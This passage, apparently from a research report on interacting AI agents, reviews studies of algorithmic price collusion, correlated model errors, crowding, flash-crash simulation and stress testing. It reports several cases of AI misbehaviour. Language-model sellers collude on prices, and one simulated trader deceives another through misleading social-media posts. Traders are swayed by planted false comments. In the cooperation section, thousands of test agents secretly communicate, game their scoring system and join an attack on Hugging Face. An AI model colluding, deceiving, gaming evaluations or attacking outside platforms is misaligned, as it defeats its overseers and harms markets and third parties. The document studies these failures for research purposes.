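A player that does understand its opponent's algorithm can steer it deliberately. In matching pennies, suppose B knows that A uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1. B shows heads in the first round, when A is at 50/50, and averages zero. A then raises its probability of heads to 55%. B shows tails in the second round and earns 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 on average, and A's update returns it to 50/50. By repeating these two rounds, B averages 0.05 per round, although careful play by A would have held B's average to zero. With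 a learning rate of 1, B would average 0.38.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024) proved in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* that, in a large class of zero-sum games, B can profit like this in proportion to the learning rate and the number of rounds. B can do so because A updates in separate steps. If A updated continuously by the same rule, B's total extra profit in matching pennies could not exceed ln 2/0.1, or about 6.9, however long they played. With separate steps, it would be about 500 over 10,000 rounds.

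Outside zero-sum games, finding the best plan can be impractical even when the opponent's rule is known. Assos and colleagues considered an opponent that always plays the best response to the whole history of play. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within whatever percentage is chosen of the highest possible payoff in every such game in a reasonable time. But their proof concerns short games in which the best and second-best results are very close. They left open whether a nearly optimal plan for a long game is easy to find.

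An algorithm's learning rule also affects how far others can exploit it. In the game from Shoham and colleagues in which Up paid better than Down in the long run, the row player could do even better by choosing Up just over a third of the time. The column player would still prefer Right, and the row player would average almost 3.67 instead of 3. Hartline explains that the row player can never get more than this in the long run against an opponent with low swap regret. In some games, a player can exceed the equivalent limit against an opponent that has only low ordinary regret.

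### Language models as sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each firm had its own copy of GPT-4. In each of 300 periods, the model received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion and no suggestion that the competitor was a program.

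Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One told the model not to do anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, and total profits were close to those of a monopoly. A merchant could easily choose either wording without expecting it to matter. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

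The models' notes suggest that one reason for the high prices was that the models were avoiding price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected pricing, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs, replaced the model's notes with a warning about price wars, and asked for a price again. The warning raised the price by 0.039 on average, while notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both experiments erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain why the effects went in opposite directions. The effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between competitive and monopoly prices, so avoiding price wars is probably only part of the explanation.

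The evidence of retaliation is weaker than for Q-learning. When a competitor's price fell by 1, the model's next price fell by about 0.10 under the first instructions and 0.02 under the second.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first instructions and GPT-5.2, a reasoning model released in December 2025. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and profits were about 43% of the way between their competitive and monopoly levels. Using a more capable model did not restore competition. Language models can also avoid competing by specialising. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that models selling several goods divided the market between them.

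### Traders that learn to hold back

*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank, describes similar experiments that Goldstein ran with Winston Dou and Yan Ji. Their simulated speculators use Q-learning and have private information about an asset's value. When they trade heavily on this information, they move the price towards the true value and reduce one another's profits. They would earn more as a group by trading less.

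The programs learned to trade cautiously when there was little random trading in the market and when there was a lot, but not when there was a moderate amount. When there was little, a large price move revealed that someone had traded too heavily, and the others responded by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot, the programs stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses, although it would have been profitable on average. Goldstein calls the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make markets less liquid and prices less informative, but an investigator who looked only for punishments would miss the second.

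In further experiments, the programs could also plan ahead. After good news, they bought until the price was above the asset's true value, then sold to traders who follow trends. This is close to the behaviour Hall imagined in "Flo". It shows that programs can learn to manipulate prices without being instructed to, at least when they can practise as much as they need. Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets, because the algorithms cannot distinguish a simulation from a real market. But, as with Flo, that depends on how realistic the simulation is.

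### How well the simulations carry over

Slow learning is the most obvious reason to doubt that Q-learning programs would collude in practice. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took 850,000 periods on average to settle. That is about 590 days if prices change every minute, and over 2,300 years if they change once a day. Profits began to rise much earlier, though, and firms could train their programs in simulations before using them to set real prices.

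Calvano and colleagues tested how useful such training would be by giving each trained program a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, because each pair had developed its own way of cooperating. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Language models largely avoid the problem, since they reached high prices within 300 periods without special training.

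The results also depend on the settings. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and to below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random. It was still 70% when the programs could choose from 100 prices instead of 15. High prices therefore occur across a range of settings, but it is hard to predict from a simulation how high they would be in a real market.

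Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits, the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689 without that instruction. Price wars came up more often in the model's notes, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future.

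Another doubt is that most of the experiments pair a program with a copy of itself. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite work by Hansen, Misra and Pai, who showed in 2021 that two identical programs without randomness always try the same prices at the same time. Since neither ever undercuts the other, neither gets data on what undercutting would earn, and prices can stay high without any strategy behind them. This does not explain the result of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs explore at random and punish price cuts, but cooperation may still be easier between programs of the same kind.

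Fish and colleagues paired language models that had different instructions, and both still charged more than the competitive price. The one whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival, which might tempt the rival's owner to copy its instructions. Both firms used the same underlying model, whereas *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets in which the models differ. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) investigates ways to keep prices down.

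Real competitors may buy the same software. Clark and Ershov could not see which product each German station used, so they do not know whether margins rose because rivals were running the same program. They recommend that competition authorities survey the industry to find out.

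## What do AI agents built on language models do when they meet?

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last pair of prices. An agent built on a language model has far more freedom, because it can do anything its tools allow and can bargain, make promises or mislead in ordinary language. The model writes the next step of a plan, software carries it out, for example by sending an email or running code, and the result goes back to the model as text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent.

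An agent built on a language model can also change tactics during a single encounter, whereas the pricing programs adapted slowly, over many thousands of periods. The model's internal settings usually stay fixed while people use it, but its next action depends on everything it has read during the task, so one message from another agent can change what it does. A forecaster would need all of that text to describe the system's state.

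Agents that work for different people are also often nearly the same program. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of deployments depend on models from three companies. They are writing for insurers, who worry that a fault in one model could lead to claims from many customers at once.

### Classifying the failures

David Manheim made an early attempt to classify what can go wrong between AI systems, in a 2018 paper later published as *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. It lists five kinds of failure:

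- Accidental steering: several systems each make a change, and the combined effect is one that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- Coordination failure: systems with compatible goals get in one another's way.
- Adversarial misalignment: one system seeks out the situations in which another's model of the world works badly.
- Input spoofing and filtering: one system feeds another false or selected information.
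- Goal co-option: one system takes control of something another depends on, such as the computer it runs on.

Language models could not yet work as agents in 2018, so Manheim had to rely on argument and on examples from simpler systems, such as poker programs.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may miscoordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that people want to compete may collude. The paper then lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. One of them, destabilising dynamics, covers the feedback loops, cycles and chaos that mathematicians have found in learning rules. It also includes phase transitions, in which a small change in conditions abruptly changes how the whole system behaves, as when adding a few drivers makes the two-road model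 alternate rather than settle. Finally, it includes distributional shift, in which other agents adapt and so create situations unlike those an agent met in training.

Such dynamics can defeat a carefully designed system. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders can never do better than to bid their true value. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and others showing that automated bidders can fail to settle on doing so. However, Hammond and colleagues knew of no chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems of early 2025. Experiments since then have mostly looked for crowding, bias and shared habits, so there is still little evidence on whether chaotic dynamics occur in such systems.

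### Why different models make the same mistakes

A large group of agents would be fairly safe if their mistakes were unrelated, because one agent's error would tend to cancel another's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

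Random choice may be too low a baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. If their errors on questions of the same difficulty are unrelated, they will be both right or both wrong on 70% of the test. An estimate based only on their overall accuracy of 60% would be 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%.

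A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for all three models. Two forecasters whose answers varied slightly and independently around 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The high correlations are therefore weak evidence that the models reason in similar ways.

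If agents in a market make the same mistake and all sell at once, the price falls whether the cause is a shared model or a misleading piece of news. The cause matters less for the market's stability than for someone who hopes to solve the problem by using different models.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much protection a large group offers. They split each trader's order into a part that corrects the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have a variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then for N traders

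```
variance of the average remainder = (1 − ρ)·σ²/N + ρ·σ²
```

Only the first term shrinks as the group grows. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found a σ² of 0.021 and a second term of 0.010, so ρ was a little under one half. With 100 traders, the variance would be about 0.0101, roughly fifty times the 0.0002 it would be if the remainders were independent.

The remainder is not always a mistake, because the scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' opinions, and a sensible trader might respond to both. Ross and colleagues found that remainders were more strongly correlated in more capable pairs of models, but not significantly more in pairs from the same company. This partly agrees with Kim and colleagues, who found that sharing a company had an effect in their much larger sets of models. The seven models Ross and colleagues tested form only 21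 pairs, with each model appearing in six, which is too little data to rule out a modest effect of sharing a company.

### How a shared reaction grows

Correlated mistakes add up, but they become much more dangerous when agents also react to the results of one another's actions. Suppose 100 traders respond to every fall in a price by each buying or selling one share per dollar of the fall, and each net share sold lowers the price by 2 cents. If 60 traders sell and 40 buy, a $1 fall is followed by falls of 40 cents and then 16 cents, and the movement dies out. If 90 sell and 10 buy, the next falls are $1.60 and then $2.56, and they keep growing. Each trader reacts as strongly as before, but more of them react in the same way. With these numbers, the falls grow whenever more than 75 traders sell.

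Ross and colleagues built a simulated market to see what agreement does. Traders run by a language model exchanged a single asset with others who traded at random. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two thirds. The traders saw a noisy estimate of this value. Agreement was helpful at this stage, in that the price followed the true value more closely when Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite replaced more of the random traders.

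The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When the true value was 120 and the price was 100, a trader who believed them would value the asset at about 90 and sell. In markets with only language-model traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error in markets with only random traders. 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

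This shows that a group can fail together, but most of the damage would probably have happened without a feedback loop, because every trader had read the same false claim. The comments also told the traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow instructions in the text they read. Although the most capable of the three models did worst, three models are too few to show that capability was the cause.

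### Crowding on to the same road

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. Adding a one-sentence warning that others might follow the tip made nearly all of them choose the same road. This is probably because each agent avoided the road it expected the others to take, and they all expected the same thing. A shared forecast fails for the same reason in the El Farol problem. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, but less completely.

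Ezaki and colleagues also ran 24 groups that mixed agents with people, with 240 participants in total. The more agents a group contained, the more unevenly it used the roads, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. If the agents had been travelling on behalf of customers, those customers would have borne most of the delay.

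Giving agents more information about one another may not help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that agents still concentrated their choices when they knew how many others were competing. The paper also describes a group task in which agents with a shared identifier all made the same choice. Giving each agent a different, private random number helped, and the group then did about as well as one whose members chose independently.

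Neil Johnson, who had earlier studied price jumps lasting less than a second, found similar trouble in a version of the El Farol problem. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. The agents fell into three groups, labelled aggressive (27%), conservative (25%) and opportunistic (48%) in the paper, and they often did worse than if they had tossed coins. This result is less damning than it sounds, because random choice at the right rate is hard to beat when agents cannot communicate. But more capable agents overloaded the system more often.

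*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) reports that the effect of sophistication depends on how scarce the resource is. When there was too little for most of the agents, sophistication made overloads worse, and when there was plenty, overloads almost disappeared. The experiment used seven models with 124 to 410 million adjustable numbers each, including versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The result may not hold for the far larger models that companies deploy as agents.

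*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), however, reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve found that language-model agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. This need not contradict the road experiments, because herding means copying what others have done, and the agents on the roads reached the same decision separately. A regulator who tested only for copying would miss agents that independently make the same decision.

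### Agents that compete

Agents that compete can also gain from one another's weaknesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants. Each customer wanted one to three particular dishes and one or two features, such as live music. The customer's agent searched a list, messaged restaurants to find out what they offered, and paid for an order. Its score was the value of the meal minus the price, and the meal was worth nothing if any requirement was unmet.

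When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total score. But as the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw, and all of them tended to accept the first offer they received. As a result, replying quickly gave a restaurant 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

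Accepting the first offer is a fault in a single agent that a company could find by testing that agent alone. In a real market, though, sellers would notice the fault and might spend money on faster replies instead of better meals, much as trading firms pay to be a few millionths of a second ahead. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether sellers would respond this way, since the restaurants' agents did not adapt over time.

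An agent can also learn to exploit another directly. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulated trader, trained by trial and error, that controlled a language model posting on a social network. It learned to use the posts to mislead a second trader that followed public mood, and raised its profit by about 50%. This deception is an example of the "input spoofing" on Manheim's list.

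*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer contest in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, known as warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others. Since instructions and data occupy the same memory, a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code or its own. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to suggest changes to warriors, tested the results in battle and kept the best.

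The researchers first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-designed ones. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or draw with 96% of the human-designed ones, but a typical one could beat or draw with only 28%, because it had adapted to one opponent. In the main experiment, each new warrior had to fight the champions of previous rounds. Across 96 separate runs, champions from later rounds did better against human-designed warriors they had never faced.

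This was real progress, whereas the rock-paper-scissors players return to their starting point. Some cycles did occur among sets of three champions, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when new warriors trained against up to ten past champions than when they trained against only the latest one. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, even though their code stayed just as varied. This convergence in behaviour was weak and became visible only when the researchers combined many runs.

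Small changes in a warrior's code can reverse the outcome of a battle. Even so, as with chaotic traffic, a warrior's average performance was easier to forecast than a single battle. A simple statistical model given only the code could explain 46% of the variation in how well warriors did against the human-designed ones.

But old champions never changed in this experiment, and each new champion made up a smaller share of the opposition than the last, so the contest was bound to slow down. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors adapt at the same time, which would be more like a market or the contest between hackers and defenders.

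### Agents that share an environment

Many agents gain nothing from one another's losses. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied agents that benefited from agreeing. The study repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent in a pair chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they differed. Each agent could see its last five rounds but was not told that it belonged to a group.

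With three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter after about 15 rounds per agent. The fourth, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of 200 settled about as quickly. Some agreement was to be expected, since the points rewarded it and people also form conventions in similar games. It was more surprising that some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference in their first round.

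Ashery and colleagues used a simpler version with two letters to trace this bias to how agents used their memories. After a particular pair of failed rounds, an agent chose the letter M 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped M and Q throughout that history, it chose Q only 45% of the time. An agent with no history showed no such bias, so a company that tested agents one at a time, without a history, would not find it.

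A group could also change its convention. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and once there were enough of them, everyone else switched. The number needed depended on the model and on the letter the group started with. This is a phase transition in Hammond and colleagues' sense, because a few extra agents could change the behaviour of the whole group.

The largest gathering of agents outside the laboratory is probably Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. They post, comment and vote, and few of them have any reason to compete. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found little sustained conversation and suggests that much of the activity may be a thin imitation of human social media. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*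 (2026) mentions continuing disputes about whether people were taking part, so it is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents.

### Cooperation that nobody planned

The most serious known case involved cooperation. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the records with a researcher from Redwood Research.

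Because of a mistake in the test, many of these agents had received impossible tasks. They worked together on ways to fool the scoring system, and one agent did much of the organising. Some agents risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to gather information for the others. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR concluded that their main motive was to find out how the scoring worked.

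The episode is closer to what Hammond and colleagues call collusion than to any of Manheim's five headings, because the agents cooperated where people had wanted them to work separately. Manheim's headings mostly describe systems that clash with, mislead or take over one another, and the episode does not fit neatly under any of them. The agents were not rivals, since one could pass without making another fail.

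METR's researchers did not have all the messages, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This makes the exact counts uncertain, but it does not cast much doubt on the cooperation, which the cooperating agents described in their own messages.

### Can anyone trace damage to the interaction?

A failure that involves several agents may still be one agent's fault. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and warned that researchers can easily confuse such failures with those caused by interaction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The faults usually began early, mostly as a bad decision or an invented fact. Most of the records already contained evidence that the agents could have used to stop the failure but did not. The agents detected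 the problem in a third of the runs and never fully undid its effects. They failed to correct mistakes in these runs, but there is little sign that their interaction caused the mistakes.

Nearly all the evidence about rivalry, crowding and shared conventions comes from laboratories. In finance, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Simulated markets with up to 1,000 agents have produced bubbles, and *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes simultaneous selling and flash crashes as plausible, but neither survey reports a real crash caused by language-model agents. This is only limited reassurance, because investigators would need records from several firms to recognise such a crash. More generally, Reid and colleagues say that when agents from different organisations meet, a failure may be beyond the reach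 of any single organisation's controls.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best candidate for real damage caused by interaction between agents. It began in a company's own test but affected an outside platform. METR found that the agents together reached goals that none could have reached alone, so their communication mattered. Faults in individual agents mattered too, since each of the 700 joined an attack outside its task, and many recognised this at the time.

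Yang and colleagues recommend separating the two causes by comparing what happened with what the same system would have done without the suspected interaction. A company that keeps copies of its agents and their tasks can approximate this comparison. OpenAI could run the same agents in a sealed environment, with and without a way to communicate, and count how many try to attack something outside their task.

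## How can the extreme behaviour of a whole system be studied directly?

Engineers usually test one program at a time, which misses what happens when programs interact. Running the same agents with and without a way to communicate tests the group as a whole. Calculating an equilibrium shows where a system could settle but not what it does on the way, and averages hide the rare, large events that can do the most damage. Anyone who wants to know how badly a system can go wrong should therefore study its joint behaviour directly, especially its extremes.

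Interaction matters in some failures, such as the crash of 6 May 2010, when the fastest traders behaved much as usual. But ordinary testing could have caught the fault at Knight Capital, and it is far cheaper than modelling a market. Studying the whole system can supplement such testing but cannot replace it.

Doyne Farmer and Spyros Skouras made the point about equilibrium in 2011, in Foresight's *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a review for the British government. According to the theory of efficient markets, prices already reflect all public information, so nobody can beat the market with a simple strategy. Farmer and Skouras accept that this is roughly true, but if it were exactly true, nobody would have a reason to find and correct mispriced shares. Some mispricing must therefore always remain, and the theory does not explain how it grows or shrinks.

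Equilibrium analysis is still useful when the algorithms' behaviour settles. It also correctly predicts the average traffic on two congested roads, even when the traffic is chaotic. Safe and Trusted AI's *Systemic responsibility in AI systems*, a research project on competing bots, starts from equilibrium to study both price cartels and flash crashes. That approach seems better suited to cartels, where prices are often stable, than to crashes.

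Whether an average is good enough depends on who is using it. Suppose a price falls by 7% and recovers within half an hour. The day's average price hardly changes, and an investor who did not trade during the fall has lost nothing. But a fund that has to sell once it has lost 5% will have sold before the recovery, so its loss is permanent.

There may be too few extreme events to learn from. Waiting for more doesn't help much, because by the time ten more market crashes have happened, traders will be using different programs. Researchers can instead simulate the participants, search a simulation for failures, extrapolate from moderately large events, or ask the participants what they would do. Each method replaces the missing data with an assumption, so its results depend on how accurate that assumption is.

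### Simulating a flash crash

In an agent-based simulation, researchers write a simple program for each kind of participant, let the programs interact, and watch what happens. Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024), in *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*, simulated the E-mini futures market in steps of a tenth of a second. Their traders send orders to an order book that works like a real exchange's. There are five kinds:

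| Trader | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fundamental traders | Buy when the price is below an estimate of the true value and sell when it is above, acting at most once every ten seconds |
| Long-term momentum traders | Follow the price trend over roughly the past hour |
| Short-term momentum traders | Follow the last few price changes |
| Noise traders | Buy and sell at random |
| Market makers | Offer to buy and to sell until their holdings reach a limit, then cancel their offers, trade at any price until their holdings are safe again, and pause |

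Gao and colleagues adjusted seven settings until the simulated prices resembled real ones. They compared how volatile the prices were, how common very large changes were, and how strongly each change was related to earlier changes and its square to earlier squares. For 6 May 2010, they used only data from the morning, before the crash. They then added a large seller that followed the mutual fund's rule of selling 9% of the previous minute's volume, starting at 2:30 p.m.

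For about 11 minutes, the market makers bought most of what the seller sold, and the price fell by 2.6%. Many of them then reached their limits, cancelled their offers and began to sell. Their selling pushed other market makers to their limits. The price fell by more than 4% in under two minutes, and for a time there were no offers to buy. Eventually the price was so low that the fundamental traders bought enough to stop the fall. In total, the price fell by about 7%, close to the real fall.

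A simulation can be run again with one condition changed, which is impossible with a real crash. Gao and colleagues found that selling a larger share of the volume made the simulated crash deeper, but only up to a share of about 5%. Beyond that, the fundamental traders' buying kept the price from falling further, so in this model, cutting the fund's target from 9% to 6% would have made little difference.

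The crash was deepest when each market maker's limit was about 8,000 contracts. When the limit was lower, market makers had fewer contracts to sell on reaching it, and when it was higher, fewer of them reached it. A regulator who slightly raised a low limit to soften the crash could therefore have made it worse.

When the fundamental traders could act as often as the market makers, the crash shrank to a small shock. This supports the explanation that crashes happen when prices move too fast for slower traders to step in and buy. Gao and colleagues take this explanation from *The deeds of speed* (Kårvik, Noss and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of England model of fast trading.

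These experiments are better evidence of how a crash can happen than of how the 2010 crash happened, because different mechanisms can evidently produce similar price curves. Gao and colleagues tuned the seller, the market makers' limits and the speed of the fundamental traders to produce a realistic crash, so the match with the real price was not a prediction. The simulated seller also started with 120,000 contracts, but the real program sold 75,000. The simulated market makers absorbed most of the early selling, whereas account records show that the fastest real traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts.

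The calibration also shows that data from a calm day may be of little use for predicting the next. Between 5 and 6 May, the best-fitting value for the strength of noise trading fell from 0.62 to 0.01, while the value for short-term momentum trading rose from 0.06 to 0.99. Either the mix of traders changed greatly overnight, or very different settings fit the data about equally well. In both cases, a model fitted on 5 May would have predicted the following afternoon poorly.

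Other simulations produce flash crashes with quite different traders. In *Rock around the Clock* (2014), fast traders cause crashes by widening the spread and all selling at once. When they cancel orders more often, crashes become more frequent but shorter. The traders in *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) have no strategy, yet their market crashes after the offers to buy briefly disappear. That model does not reproduce the long period of volatile prices after the 2010 crash, because its traders cannot react to volatility. Since such different models all produce crashes, a crash apparently does not require clever strategies, and producing one is a weak test of whether a model is right.

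### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random simulation is a slow way to find rare failures. If a failure happens once in a million runs, 1,000 runs have only a 0.1% chance of including it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) developed a method that searches for failures deliberately and applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend.

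A search program takes control of the chance events in the simulation, which here are the pilots' own manoeuvres. It learns by trial and error to maximise this score:

```
at every step:               log(probability of the chosen manoeuvre)
at the end, after a failure: a fixed bonus
at the end, if no failure:   −(closest distance between the aircraft)
```

The program uses the distance to detect when it is getting closer to a failure. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than none, and the program then looks for the most probable one. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one violent manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would cause a failure, and so would three slightly unusual turns with probabilities of 1 in 20 each. The logarithms add up to −11.5 for the manoeuvre and −9.0 for the turns, so the program chooses the turns,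 which have a combined probability of 1 in 8,000. Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough, so engineers learn more from a failure that could plausibly happen.

Lee and colleagues counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. With two aircraft, the search found a failure in 18 of 100 starting situations. In a separate comparison, random sampling found no failures in the same computing time as the search. Lee and colleagues chose situations in which the aircraft were already likely to come close, and the search then steered them together, so the 18% is not an accident rate.

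With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 situations, and some of these came from the way the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go round it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so all three got the same instruction and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, so finding it again was a good sign for the method. Because the rule works for any two aircraft, testing every pair would not reveal the problem. Testing pairs is not enough in larger systems either, and these have many more groups to test. Ten algorithms, for example, form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more.

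The search also exposed a kind of overshoot in TCAS, the system that ACAS X was to replace. In one encounter, the aircraft received their instructions just as they passed through the same altitude, so obeying brought them back towards it. The system then reversed the instructions, but the pilots took several seconds to respond and the aircraft crossed in altitude again. They crossed three times before the failure. Drivers who respond too strongly to yesterday's traffic make a similar mistake.

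A variant of the method searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. Among 27,000 paths in each direction, Lee and colleagues found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. A company replacing one trading program with another could use such a comparison to find what the change might make worse.

A search that finds no failures may have missed one. Its estimates of likelihood also depend on the probabilities it is given. Lee and colleagues believe that their simulation exaggerated the risk of sudden manoeuvres because it left out the earlier warnings that real pilots receive. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to self-driving cars and reports that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network guides the search, found more probable failures with less computation.

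A researcher could try the same approach on a simulated market, using the number of offers left in the order book instead of the distance between aircraft. But unlike pilots, who don't profit from near-collisions, traders may profit from a market crash. Once traders adapt, last year's most likely path to a crash may no longer be likely, so the researcher would need to repeat the search with new probabilities.

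### Extrapolating from large events to larger ones

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how often very large events happen from the frequency of moderately large ones. They often assume a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x shrinks in proportion to x raised to the power −α. The smaller α is, the fatter the tail, meaning that very large events are more common. The Hill estimator, one of the measures that Gao and colleagues used to compare simulated and real prices, calculates α from the largest values:

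```
α = k / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + ... + ln(xₖ/u)]
chance of exceeding x = (k/n) · (x/u)^(−α)
```

Here n is the number of observations, x₁ to xₖ are the k largest, and u is the next largest, which serves as a threshold.

Suppose that in 1,000 trading days, about four years, the six largest daily falls in a market were 3.0%, 1.8%, 1.4%, 1.2%, 1.1% and 1.0%. The threshold u is 1.0% and k is 5. The five logarithms add up to 2.30, so α is 5/2.30, or about 2.17. The estimated chance of a fall of more than 10% on a given day is then 0.005 × 10^(−2.17), about 1 in 30,000, or once every 120 years or so. A bell curve with the same chance of a fall of more than 1% would make a 10% fall practically impossible.

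The estimate is very uncertain. If the worst day had brought a fall of 6% instead of 3%, α would be 1.67 and we would expect a 10% fall once every 37 years. The standard error of α is roughly α divided by the square root of k, which is about 0.97 for the original estimate. Moving that estimate by one standard error in either direction changes the expected frequency of a 10% fall to once in 13 years or once in 1,100. To cut the standard error to a tenth, we would need 500 large falls instead of five, which would take 400 years to collect at the same rate.

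Data recorded every second accumulate much faster, so Gao and colleagues could study the tail of one-second price changes within a single day. But a crash is a series of such changes. Knowing how often the price drops sharply in one second is not enough to work out how often many drops will follow one another, which is what interaction between algorithms affects.

Extrapolation also requires the right kind of tail. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, some of which are power laws and some of which have a maximum. The share of traffic on one of two roads can't exceed 100%, for example, but a power law fitted to moderately crowded days would eventually predict shares above that. The method also assumes that the process generating the data stays the same. Traders and regulators change their behaviour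 after every serious crash, so the older half of a long record may not describe the current market.

### Asking everyone at once

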